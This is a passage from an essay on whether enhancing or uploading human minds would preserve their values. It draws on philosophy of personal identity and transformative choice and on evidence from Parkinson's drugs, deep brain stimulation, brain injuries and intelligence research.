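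But the opponent doubted that people have an exact underlying preference. Introspection changes a person, so it might alter the preference it was supposed to find. Preferences may also support each other in a loop. The woman might value honesty partly because her friends do, and have chosen those friends because they were honest. Nobody could trace such reasons back to a core that explains the rest. If people are like this, there may be no single answer to what the woman would want after full reflection. Some changes could still be wrong according to every answer she might reach, and losing interest in her children is presumably one.

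The opponent accepted that if an exact preference exists, any departure from it is bad. People could then upgrade by successive approximation, changing themselves according to their best guess about what they most deeply want, then guessing again with better minds. The other participant replied that the guess might be awful. A mathematician who improves an estimate in rounds has a fixed target and a fixed way of checking her work. Each round of upgrading, however, changes the person who does the checking, so the guesses could settle on something the original person never wanted.

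The opponent also found it hard to imagine ever choosing to become an agent with exact, unchanging preferences. The other side replied that nobody had proposed this. The proposal was to build a tool that would make things develop as people wished, and it would let them stay inconsistent and changeable for a while if they wanted to. Both sides wanted people to be able to grow, but they disagreed about whether people could do so safely without something fixed to guide them.

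### Extrapolated volition

Both sides relied on the idea of extrapolated volition, which *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had proposed as the basis for a Friendly AI's goal. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. His volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

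Learning one extra fact barely changes Fred, but Yudkowsky also allowed for a Fred who thinks faster, has grown up further alongside other people and is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky used "humane" to describe what human beings wish they were, rather than what they are.

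Yudkowsky measured the distance between a person and her extrapolated self by how hard it would be to explain that self's conclusions to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree with them once they were explained. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before they seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find them incomprehensible. Yudkowsky trusted very distant selves more to forbid things than to demand them. If such a self probably placed enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason that people today could follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them.

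He never thought that present values should be final, and he wanted his scheme to leave room for moral progress. He pointed out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and that people a few years from now may be horrified by something that seems normal today.

An AI that extrapolates the woman's volition only predicts a wiser version of her, so she can still object if the prediction looks wrong. An upgrade changes the woman herself, and the changed woman makes the next decision. Unless the upgrade changes her in the way that knowing more would, it also doesn't show what she would value if she knew more. A treatment that makes her cleverer but happens to dull her empathy shows what she would value with less empathy. Emulation would therefore not remove the guesswork, as Nesov's opponent hoped it would, because people would have to guess whether the upgraded people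 were wiser instead of guessing what wiser people would value.

### A promise to a man who has changed

Philosophers have also considered disagreements between earlier and later selves in cases that don't involve uploads. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self, but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

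Parfit thought the wife might plausibly feel that she was still bound. Normally, a person can release someone from a promise. A smoker who told a friend to withhold his cigarettes can't release the friend by begging for them, but only because addiction clouds his judgement. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so under the normal rule his wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks the man she made the promise to has, in some sense, ceased to exist. This made sense to Parfit because he believed that a person's identity over time consists of physical connections and psychological ones, such as memory and character, and that the psychological ones can weaken by degrees.

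If the woman in the clinic were an upload, she could make a similar arrangement. She might tell the engineers to restore her from a backup if she ever stopped caring about her children, no matter what she said at that point.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) found a flaw in the Russian's plan. If the husband has become a new self who can't release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to bind that new self, because he was giving away land that somebody else would inherit. Beck added that the husband still has many of his old memories and traits, so he should keep some power to release her. The wife would also have changed over twenty years, which might leave her with little obligation to keep her younger self's promise.

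The same problem arises for the upload. If the woman without empathy is the same person as before, she can change her mind about the backup. If she is somebody else, the earlier woman has ordered engineers to erase a stranger. The earlier woman has more authority before the treatment, because nobody else exists yet to be harmed if she refuses it. Parfit also thought people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, so she might be wrong to risk her empathy for no good reason, even if losing it would never bother her.

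### Deciding to become somebody unfamiliar

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagined someone whose friends have all become vampires. They love it and say that no human could understand what it is like. Paul thought it would be suspect to rely on their enthusiasm alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Testimony from the clinic's past patients would be unreliable for the same reason.

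Paul argued that some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, lead to experiences that teach people something they couldn't learn in any other way and also change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as another example. In a passage quoted in *Experience Transformation and Imagination*, Paul describes would-be parents as having to choose between earlier and later selves with different preferences, when the earlier self lacks crucial information.

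Paul recommended that people make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. That seems a poor way for the woman to decide about her empathy, since her children would have to live with the result. But her decision is easier than the vampire's in one respect. She can't know what it will be like to be the later woman, but she mainly wants to know whether that woman will look after her children and tell the truth, and other patients' families could tell her something about that.

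In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argued that a person should give each of her past, present and future selves a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values those selves would put on it. Suppose staying as she is scores zero, the present woman rates life without empathy at −10, and the contented later woman would rate it at +6. With equal weights, the average is −2, so she should refuse. If the later woman gets three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 6 = +2, so she should accept.

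The weights therefore matter a great deal, and Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in choosing them. An upload might live thousands of contented years after a change. If every year counted equally, her future selves would eventually outweigh her present self on almost any change that left them happy. A clinic could then justify nearly any change by making sure its patients were content afterwards.

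In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Nicholas Agar compared radical enhancement to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens are satisfied and want everyone else to join them. Someone who knew she would feel the same way afterwards would still have a reason to avoid being taken over. Agar didn't object to moderate enhancement, but he thought that much of what people care about, in sport or relationships for example, depends on having roughly human abilities, and that radically enhanced people would lose their connection to it.

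Bostrom had defended the other side in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). By "posthuman" he meant someone whose health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what people can now reach without new technology. He argued that some such lives would be very good, and that growing into one could be good for a present-day person. Children can't appreciate much of what adults enjoy, yet few adults think growing up was a mistake.

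The comparison with growing up is encouraging, but adults can remember being children, and every child grows into a kind of being that already exists in large numbers. Nobody has yet been posthuman and described it to the rest of us. The way people become posthuman may also matter as much as the result. Bostrom claimed only that *some* posthuman lives would be good, so someone could agree with him and still share Agar's fear of particular changes.

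### Working towards a new value

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, has described a way of acquiring values that depends heavily on the person's own efforts. *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophical Quarterly, gives the example of Gina, a college student deciding whether to take a course in music appreciation. Gina doesn't value classical music very much, but she has glimpsed enough in it to be dissatisfied with her indifference, and she hopes the course will give her something she can't yet describe.

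In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) explained why it is puzzling that people can change their own values. People can endorse only what they already value, so Gina, who doesn't yet love music, can't come to love it just by approving of the idea. If her new love follows logically from her old values, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it has no rational connection with them, it just happened to her, and she can't take credit for it. Callard's solution was to let the later self set the standard. Gina looks up to the woman who will love music and tries to become her. Teachers can help, but they can't do this for her. Her own part shows in her struggle to stay interested and her repeated attempts to get it right, without knowing exactly what that would mean.

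The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* contrasts gradually coming to hold new values with the assumption that a person makes one simple decision to be changed and the transformation then unfolds by itself. That assumption fairly describes agreeing to an operation that changes one's values. But a woman who comes to care about prisoners over several years of visiting them has developed that concern through her own actions, unlike a woman who wakes from an operation with the same feelings.

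Callard's account also causes trouble for extrapolated volition. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning a new value isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so nobody could find the reason for learning it by rationally extrapolating from present desires. Yudkowsky's scheme uses more than desires and logic. It includes growing up among other people, so it could in principle include Gina's course. But a different teacher might have led Gina to different values. Yudkowsky called this kind of unpredictability "spread", and he wanted the AI to leave the options open where there was a lot of it.

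### Telling growth from damage

The most obvious way for a clinic to decide whether a change is acceptable is to ask the woman beforehand. If she understood that a treatment would dull her empathy, she would refuse it, as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But the clinic might advertise it as freedom from other people's moods, and after a bad month she might agree to it. She may well also wrongly refuse the treatment that would make her care about the prisoners, because she doesn't care about them yet and would have to give up every Saturday. Asking only the earlier self therefore tends to rule out growth she can't yet appreciate, and it allows damage if the clinic describes it attractively.

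If the clinic asks her afterwards instead, she will probably approve of both changes, so the clinic can't use her approval to tell them apart. She might even approve only of the worse one. The woman who visits prisoners may find their misery so hard to bear that she wishes she had never had the treatment, while the woman without empathy has no complaints.

The clinic does much better if it requires that both the earlier and the later woman would approve of the change after careful reflection. The earlier woman would be glad to care about prison once she understood what it was like, and the later woman would presumably agree once she had thought past her distress. But the earlier woman would not be glad to find her friends boring, however long she thought about it. The later woman's opinion still matters, because some changes sound wonderful in advance and turn out badly.

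However, nobody can say how much reflection is enough. If the earlier woman has to understand everything the later woman understands, she may have to become as clever, which would mean upgrading her before finding out whether she approves of the upgrade. Requiring both women to approve also gives the earlier one a veto, and earlier selves can be wrong. Suppose Parfit's Russian had been a young landowner who was devoted to serfdom and afraid of becoming lenient. If his devotion would have survived any amount of reflection, the clinic would have to count his later kindness as a loss. We can hope reflection would have changed his mind, but there is no guarantee it would change everyone's.

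It is also not enough for each version of the woman to approve of the next. The clinic has to keep asking what her original version would have thought, even long after that version no longer exists.

The clinic could also consider what caused the change, and accept it if it came from reasons rather than tampering. The woman visits prisoners because she has understood something true about their lives, and the same understanding might move people who had never been treated. Surgery improved her understanding, but that doesn't seem to discredit it, just as an eye operation doesn't discredit what a patient sees afterwards. But nothing she learned explains why she lost her empathy. In 2009, one of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar distinction between learning new values as people naturally do and deleting the part of the brain responsible for empathy.

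But many good changes don't come through reasons. Nobody argues a man into loving his newborn daughter, and if depression has left him cold towards her, a drug may restore his affection by altering his brain chemistry. Reasoning can also lead to bad changes. Someone can read and argue for years until he believes that pity is a weakness, and he may admire his future ruthless self as sincerely as Gina admires a woman who loves music. In a deep upgrade, engineers may even rebuild the circuits that determine which considerations a person sees as reasons, and it would then be hard to say whether she had been persuaded or tampered with.

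A clinic that checked both whether the woman approves of her changed values on reflection and what caused the change would get both of her cases right. It would have the most trouble when an upgrade had changed how she reflects.

### What an upgrade has to preserve

The argument that upgrading a mind is no easier than building one is strongest if an upgrade must preserve the woman's exact preference, because nobody could confirm that it did without a theory of preference. But if people have no exact preference, as Nesov's opponent suspected, then that requirement makes no sense. Upgraders would need a looser aim, and so would designers who hope to give an AI a person's exact preference.

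The aim might be only to prevent value drift, meaning changes that the original woman would reject on reflection. This leaves a lot of room for growth, and the argument still holds because it doesn't require her values to stay fixed. So it isn't enough to reply that people's values change all the time. Somebody still has to distinguish the prison visits from the lost empathy, and judge harder cases too, in a mind that may no longer work like a human one.

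The possibility of growth weakens Nesov's claim that many small changes would add up to losing nearly everything. If the woman would happily let many of her present concerns change, fewer of those changes count as losses. But random damage to the things she would insist on keeping would still be a loss, and nobody knows how much of her mind those things involve.

The clinic could also focus on protecting her ability to correct herself. For that she needs empathy, curiosity and friends who will tell her when she is wrong. Protecting these does not require a complete list of her values, and it takes far less knowledge than a theory of preference would. After a modest upgrade, her family would have a fair chance of noticing if she had become colder, and psychologists already have imperfect tests for some kinds of empathy. This approach would be less useful after a deep upgrade, which might change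 the standards by which she corrects herself. How well it works therefore depends largely on whether a brain can become much more intelligent without changing those standards.

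## How much a brain can change before its values do

Nobody has yet made a person much more intelligent, so we can't directly test whether their values would survive the change. But doctors alter adult brains every day with drugs and electrodes, injury and disease alter them more drastically, and people already differ a great deal in intelligence. Researchers have studied all of these, but they have seldom measured values, meaning what people care about on reflection. They have mostly measured personality (how someone habitually feels and behaves) or impulse control (whether someone can stop themselves acting on a want). Either can change in a patient whose values stay the same.

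### Parkinson's drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain control movement and affects how attractive a reward seems. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some who had never cared for gambling then gamble away their savings, and others can't stop shopping, eating or seeking sex.

In the DOMINION study of 2010, Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues looked for these four problems in 3,090 patients. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that they interviewed patients chosen at random from those visiting clinics in the United States and Canada, and that a drug manufacturer supported the study. Weintraub's team found at least one of the problems in 17.1 per cent of patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of the rest. *Contributing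 Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap in Luxembourg, where 15.4 per cent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 others were affected.

One round of interviews can't show that the drug came before the gambling, so a French team followed a group of patients over time. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* gives their number as 411. Corvol (2018) reported in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* that about 46 per cent developed an impulse-control disorder within five years. The disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment each went with more risk, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drug.

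U.S. Pharmacist's *Parkinson's Disease Itself Might Be Linked to Impulse-Control Disorders* raises the possibility that the disease itself may be partly to blame. But *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* found similar rates of symptoms in 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any drugs and 143 healthy people. Of the patients, 1.2 per cent had symptoms of problem gambling, compared with 0.7 per cent of the healthy group, in which problem eating was slightly more common. Some patients prescribed agonists for restless legs have also started gambling.

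How often this happens is much less certain than whether it happens. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, found such disorders in 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai. In southern Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90. Some of the difference probably arises because the Brazilian study counted symptoms from a questionnaire, while the Shanghai study required a specialist to confirm each case. Patients also differ in their risk. A Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found that those with the disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill.

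All these studies measured impulse control. A man who gambles away his pension and hides the letters from his wife presumably still cares about her, or he wouldn't hide them. Like a smoker, he has a new want that is too strong for him. But clinicians say patients often experience these urges as their own wishes, so a patient may see nothing to report. The woman in the clinic might be reassured that most patients recover once they stop the drug. She might be less reassured that doctors took years to notice how commonly a drug given to help people move also changed what some of them wanted.

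### Electrodes in the brain

Surgeons can also treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which sends a steady train of pulses through electrodes placed deep in the brain. The surgeons aim at circuits for movement, but circuits for emotion and motivation run close by. This treatment resembles the woman's upgrades more than a drug does, since an engineer adds hardware to an adult brain and then adjusts it.

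Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and three months after. The patients scored lower on persistence and on self-transcendence (roughly, feeling part of something larger than oneself) after surgery. Their relatives also reported that the patients thought ahead less. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, points out that Pham's patients rated themselves as unchanged on this trait. If the relatives were right, the patients had become more impulsive without noticing it.

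In the study that came nearest to measuring values, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Their answers included humour, kindness, integrity and a sharp mind. Each patient, and a partner or relative, then marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, and did so again after six and twelve months. Of the 49 patients who finished, 23 rose substantially on at least one characteristic and 4 fell. The relatives' ratings gave almost the same numbers. Of the five falls that patients reported, two were in mental ability and only one was in the category that included integrity and loyalty.

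That is good news for the woman, but the study has limits. Parkinson's disease and its drugs had already changed these people, so many of the gains may have been returns to how they were before. The study had no comparison group without surgery. It also measured how strongly patients showed a characteristic, so it could miss someone who behaves as loyally as ever but cares less about the people she is loyal to. Still, a clinic could easily copy the method. The woman would name her love for her children and her hatred of lying, and her family would help judge whether she still had them.

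Most other studies don't address this question. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* and found very little evidence that broad traits such as agreeableness change. But most of the studies were small enough to miss a moderate change, only one was a randomised trial, and hardly any looked at patients' goals or values.

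Philosophers and doctors have disagreed about how to interpret this thin evidence. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles and concluded that ethicists had built a large debate on very few cases. Of the 64 first-hand studies they found, 43 did not support a direct link between stimulation and changes in personality or the sense of self. The studies that did report such changes covered at most 168 people, out of about 150,000 who had received the treatment. Critics replied that nobody had asked the rest. Where researchers did ask, some patients reported changes, and in an earlier study by Gilbert, 47 per cent described some feeling of estrangement from themselves. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, took a middle position, which they called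 deflating the bubble without bursting it. That seems reasonable, because the 47 per cent figure comes from one small group and can't be generalised to all 150,000 patients either.

Some of the changes may also restore an earlier personality. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes an Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers, interviewed before surgery and nine months after it. Illness had already changed the patients' personalities, and stimulation brought some of them back to the way their families remembered them. A clinic that compared these patients only with how they were just before surgery would record this as a change away from their starting point.

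Doctors can sometimes consult the earlier mind by switching the current off, as they did with a Dutch patient whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. The current let him move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors turned it off and asked which he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Few people would have guessed his answer, and the doctors could get it only because they could undo the change in minutes.

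### Antidepressants and psychedelics

Antidepressants change personality more than improved mood alone would explain. Tony Tang and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 adults with major depression to the drug paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine became less neurotic (less prone to worry and distress) and more outgoing. Their neuroticism changed nearly seven times as much, and their extraversion about three and a half times as much, as in placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. Most people would welcome both changes, so this is weak evidence of value drift, but it shows that a common drug can shift normally stable traits.

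Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) measured something closer to a value, which was how much money people would give up to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. They gave 175 healthy volunteers a single dose of a drug or a placebo. People on placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. People on citalopram, an antidepressant, gave up about 60p and 73p. People on levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, did not pay extra to spare the stranger. Neither drug changed how much the shocks hurt.

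So one dose changed the price that healthy people put on a stranger's pain, at least for an afternoon. Whether it changed their values is harder to say. People who are tired or in a hurry may also be less generous, and nobody concludes that they have stopped caring about strangers. But an upgrade that made the levodopa effect permanent would be very close to what the woman fears, and she probably wouldn't notice that the price had changed by a few pence.

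The evidence on psychedelics is about personality and belief. Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2011) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. Those who had a mystical experience became more open to new ideas and feelings, and remained more open than before over a year later. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed 866 people who were about to attend psychedelic ceremonies. Afterwards, on average, they had moved away from the view that everything is physical, and the shift lasted up to six months. People who sign up for such a ceremony may be hoping for this kind of change, and the survey had no comparable group who did not attend. Believing that the universe is conscious, for example, is not a value, though it could easily change how a person thinks she should live.

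### Injuries that leave intelligence alone

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, can change how people treat others while hardly affecting their test scores. One patient, known as EVR, had surgery for a tumour there in his thirties. Afterwards his IQ was still well above average, and he could reason about moral problems on paper as well as anyone. Yet he lost his job and his savings, and two marriages failed.

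Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In one dilemma, a group is hiding from soldiers, and a crying baby will give everyone away unless its parent smothers it. The six were much more willing than the others to approve of such an act if it would save more lives, but they answered ordinary moral questions normally.

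Some philosophers think the six gave the correct answers, so the study doesn't prove that their morality got worse. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) studied nine patients with similar damage whose judgments are harder to defend. These patients were unusually lenient towards people who had tried and failed to harm someone, even when they had attempted murder. They seemed to judge by the result and give little weight to the intention.

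An early injury seems to do more harm. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes, yet they stole, lied and showed little guilt. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems like young children. This matters for enhancement before birth because its supporters count on an ordinary upbringing to supply ordinary values, and it didn't do so for these two people, whose brains were damaged.

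Disease can change people even more. Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) examined 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia, which destroys the front and sides of the brain. Seven had changed dramatically in things like their politics, religion or style of dress. In six of them, the damage was mainly in the right frontal lobe.

These injuries are the best evidence that intelligence and concern for others depend on partly separate circuits. Engineers might therefore be able to improve the woman's intelligence without affecting her concern for others. They might also damage that concern without noticing, because she would still do very well on tests of reasoning.

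### How much people change anyway

People who have never had treatment change too, and any study of upgraded people would have to subtract that change. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies that had measured the same people's personalities at least twice, usually about seven years apart. They looked at whether people kept their places relative to each other, using a correlation that would be 1 if nobody changed places. The correlation was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A separate analysis found that people also tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40.

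Much less of a person's character remains over longer periods. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at 14, and had them rated again at 77. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. Teachers and old people probably mean different things by "conscientious", which would hide some real stability. In an American study, 1,795 people answered the same questionnaire twice, 50 years apart, and the correlation between their scores was about 0.3.

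Researchers have studied values less. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that their values were about as stable as personality usually is over such a period. Participants rated how important things like tradition, security or helping others were to them. This questionnaire would detect that a woman had stopped caring about honesty in general, but probably not that she had become a little less attached to her children.

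People's values ordinarily change over time, so slow drift caused by an upgrade is hard to detect. If a thousand people had an upgrade at 30 and their values had shifted somewhat by 50, researchers would need a similar group without the upgrade to tell how much it had contributed. A single patient has no such group, so she can only ask whether she has changed more than people usually do, and in which direction.

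### People who are already very clever

If being cleverer made people care less about others, cleverer people alive today should be less kind. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined studies covering 162,636 people and examined how intelligence correlates with the main personality traits. Cleverer people were somewhat more open to ideas (a correlation of 0.20) and very slightly less neurotic. Intelligence was essentially unrelated to conscientiousness and to agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. Other researchers have found that it is also essentially unrelated to psychopathic traits.

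A genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far the genetic variants that raise one trait also raise another. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) studied intelligence in 269,867 people and found that the variants that raised it tended to lower the risk of schizophrenia (about −0.2) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (about −0.4), and to raise the chance of autism (about 0.25).

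A correlation of 0.25 matters much more for a large increase than for a small one. On the simplified model in which Benson-Tilsen's target requires an increase of 8.4 genetic standard deviations, the genetic tendency to autism would rise by 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 standard deviations. An average child in the group would then have as strong a tendency as someone now in the top 2 per cent. The risk of schizophrenia would fall by almost as much. Autism is not a loss of values, and parents could choose to select against the side effect. Geneticists also measured the correlation in ordinary people, and it may not hold for such a large increase. The same arithmetic applies to any correlated trait that affects what people care about, including traits nobody has measured.

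The choice of measure matters too. Geneticists have often studied how long people stay in school, because far more people have reported it than have taken an IQ test. Perline Demange and colleagues (2021) separated the genetic influences on schooling that work through cognitive ability from those that don't. The non-cognitive influences, which presumably work through traits like ambition and curiosity, were associated with a *higher* risk of schizophrenia. A clinic that selected embryos using a genetic score for schooling would be selecting for motives as well as intelligence.

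Lewis Terman began following 1,528 Californian children with high IQs in 1921, and most grew into healthy, fairly conventional adults. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several thousand more since the 1970s. David Lubinski and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,650 of its members at about age 50, all of whom had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability at 13. They had done very well at work and were generally happy with their families and relationships. In an earlier study, 203 members answered a questionnaire about their values at 13 and again at 33. Their strongest values at 13 predicted their strongest values at 33 better than chance, but far from perfectly.

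Nothing in these studies suggests that exceptional intelligence makes people cold. However, Terman relied partly on teachers to suggest children, and they may have passed over troublesome ones. More importantly, these people were clever from the start, and none of them went from average to exceptional at 40, so the studies are more useful to parents thinking about embryos than to the woman. The rarest group in the mathematical study was at about one in 10,000, or 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly half of what Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

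### Mice with extra neurons

The reader who told Benson-Tilsen about antisocial mice gave no reference. The closest published match seems to be an experiment by Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues (2014), who injected a drug into the brains of mouse embryos. The drug briefly increased the number of cells that produce neurons for the upper layers of the cortex, and the mice grew up with too many of these neurons. They showed less interest in other mice than normal mice do and groomed themselves repetitively. The team described this as resembling autism. Aggression was not among its main findings, so the reader may also have had other experiments in mind.

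Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) got a better result with a gentler method. They gave mice ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have and that probably helped the human cortex grow. These mice also had a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons, but they were less anxious than normal mice and better at adjusting when a task they had learned changed. Extra neurons therefore don't have to make an animal antisocial, and the effect seems to depend on how and when they are added.

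Other changes that improve learning have also changed what animals avoid. In 1999 researchers gave mice extra copies of one part of a receptor that strengthens connections between neurons. The mice learned faster and remembered longer, but a later study found that they were also more sensitive to lasting pain. In other mice, researchers partly disabled an enzyme called PDE4B. These mice solved problems better, but they also spent more time in bright open spaces and were less afraid of the smell of cat urine.

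In several of these experiments, a change that made a mouse better at learning also changed what it feared or sought. Mice have few values to lose, though, and we can't ask them what they would want on reflection. The mouse results are a better fit than the human data on intelligence and personality for Yudkowsky's suspicion that ability and motivation share mechanisms. This may be because the human data come from thousands of small differences that mostly cancel out, whereas each mouse had one large change.

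### Why evolution hasn't done it already

The cat also illustrates the argument from evolution. If disabling an enzyme makes a mouse cleverer, one should ask why wild mice still have the enzyme. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) turned Bostrom's rule of thumb into a method for judging enhancements. For each proposed change, one looks for a reason evolution would not have made it even though it would be good for us. If there isn't one, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They sorted the possible reasons into three kinds.

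One reason is that conditions have changed, as they have for food and childbirth, the two cases that Yudkowsky's commenters raised. Demands have changed too, and a talent for abstract mathematics is far more useful now than it was to a hunter. When this is the reason, the extra intelligence may require more food but leave values unchanged.

Natural selection favours leaving descendants, which isn't always what people want. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied 129,808 people born in Iceland between 1910 and 1990, and found that those with more genetic variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children. The variants were slowly becoming rarer, although most Icelandic parents would presumably be glad if their child had them.

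This kind of reason needs more care where values are concerned, because evolution has favoured some motives that people treasure. Suppose a variant makes people cleverer but is rare because its carriers lose interest in their children. Someone who cared only about intelligence could say that evolution hasn't selected for what we value, and go ahead. The woman in the clinic couldn't, because she values the interest in children that evolution has favoured.

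Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. It works by small steps, each of which has to survive, so it can't reach a design if every path to it passes through a worse one. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix: a slightly smaller one might become inflamed more easily, so selection could preserve an organ that people would be better off without. Evolution can also be too slow. Mildly harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection takes a very long time to remove one that lowers intelligence by only a tiny amount.

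That last point is the best answer supporters of genetic enhancement have. If many of the helpful versions of genes are just the undamaged ones, collecting them in one child would do what selection is already doing, only faster. But this probably doesn't explain all the variation, since some common variants may persist because they help in one way and harm in another.

Evolution had no way to try electrodes, extra tissue or rewritten uploads, so the fact that it never produced them is no reason to suspect a hidden cost. They may still have one, since evolution never tested them.

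### Circuits that work until they don't

Biologists have learned a good deal about how much change a nervous system can absorb, mostly from animals much simpler than mice. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach, varying the properties of its neurons and the strength of their connections. More than 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another. This result counts against Yudkowsky's claim that brains work only within a very narrow range. Neurons also adjust themselves to bring their activity back to normal, which helps an animal keep working as its parts wear out.

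Marder's laboratory then warmed real circuits from crabs. Between about 7 and 23 °C, roughly the range the crabs experience in the sea, the rhythm sped up but the neurons kept firing in the right order. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals, although their circuits had behaved alike until then. The circuits recovered when the researchers cooled them.

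Yudkowsky described something close to this in 2009, a system that is robust only under the conditions its ancestors met. Engineers find the same in complicated machines, where protection against familiar faults often adds parts that can fail in unfamiliar ways. The differences between the crabs point to another difficulty for the clinic. People whose brains work equally well may have different underlying settings, so a treatment that did no harm to a hundred volunteers might still break something in the woman's brain.

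Much depends on whether the brain's parts are separate enough that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved simple circuits in a computer to study how such separation might arise. When the task stayed the same, the circuits became efficient but had no clear modules. When the task kept switching among several with the same sub-problems, the circuits evolved a distinct module for each sub-problem and adapted quickly to each switch. Human ancestors also faced changing circumstances, which gives some reason to expect modules in the brain, and patients like EVR show that it has some. But a module for weighing other people's interests would have evolved to use information from a human-sized intellect, and nobody knows what it would do with information from a much larger one.

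People born with intelligence as rare as up to about one in 10,000 seem to care about much the same things as everyone else. Among adults whose brains doctors have altered, most keep the characteristics they value, a minority change, and some of those who change don't notice. Hardly any of these adults became more intelligent, so their cases are only a rough guide to what an upgrade would do. There is no human evidence about intelligence that occurs once in a trillion people. The crabs are a reason not to extrapolate from the cases we have, because their circuits showed no sign of trouble at 20 degrees from which anyone could have predicted what would happen at 30.

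## Whether small, tested steps stop drift from building up

The crabs' circuits broke down suddenly, but a mind could also lose its values without anything breaking. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, even for a million dollars, because he is still a pacifist when he decides. In the 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering him a weaker pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anybody, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts the offer and then receives the same one again.

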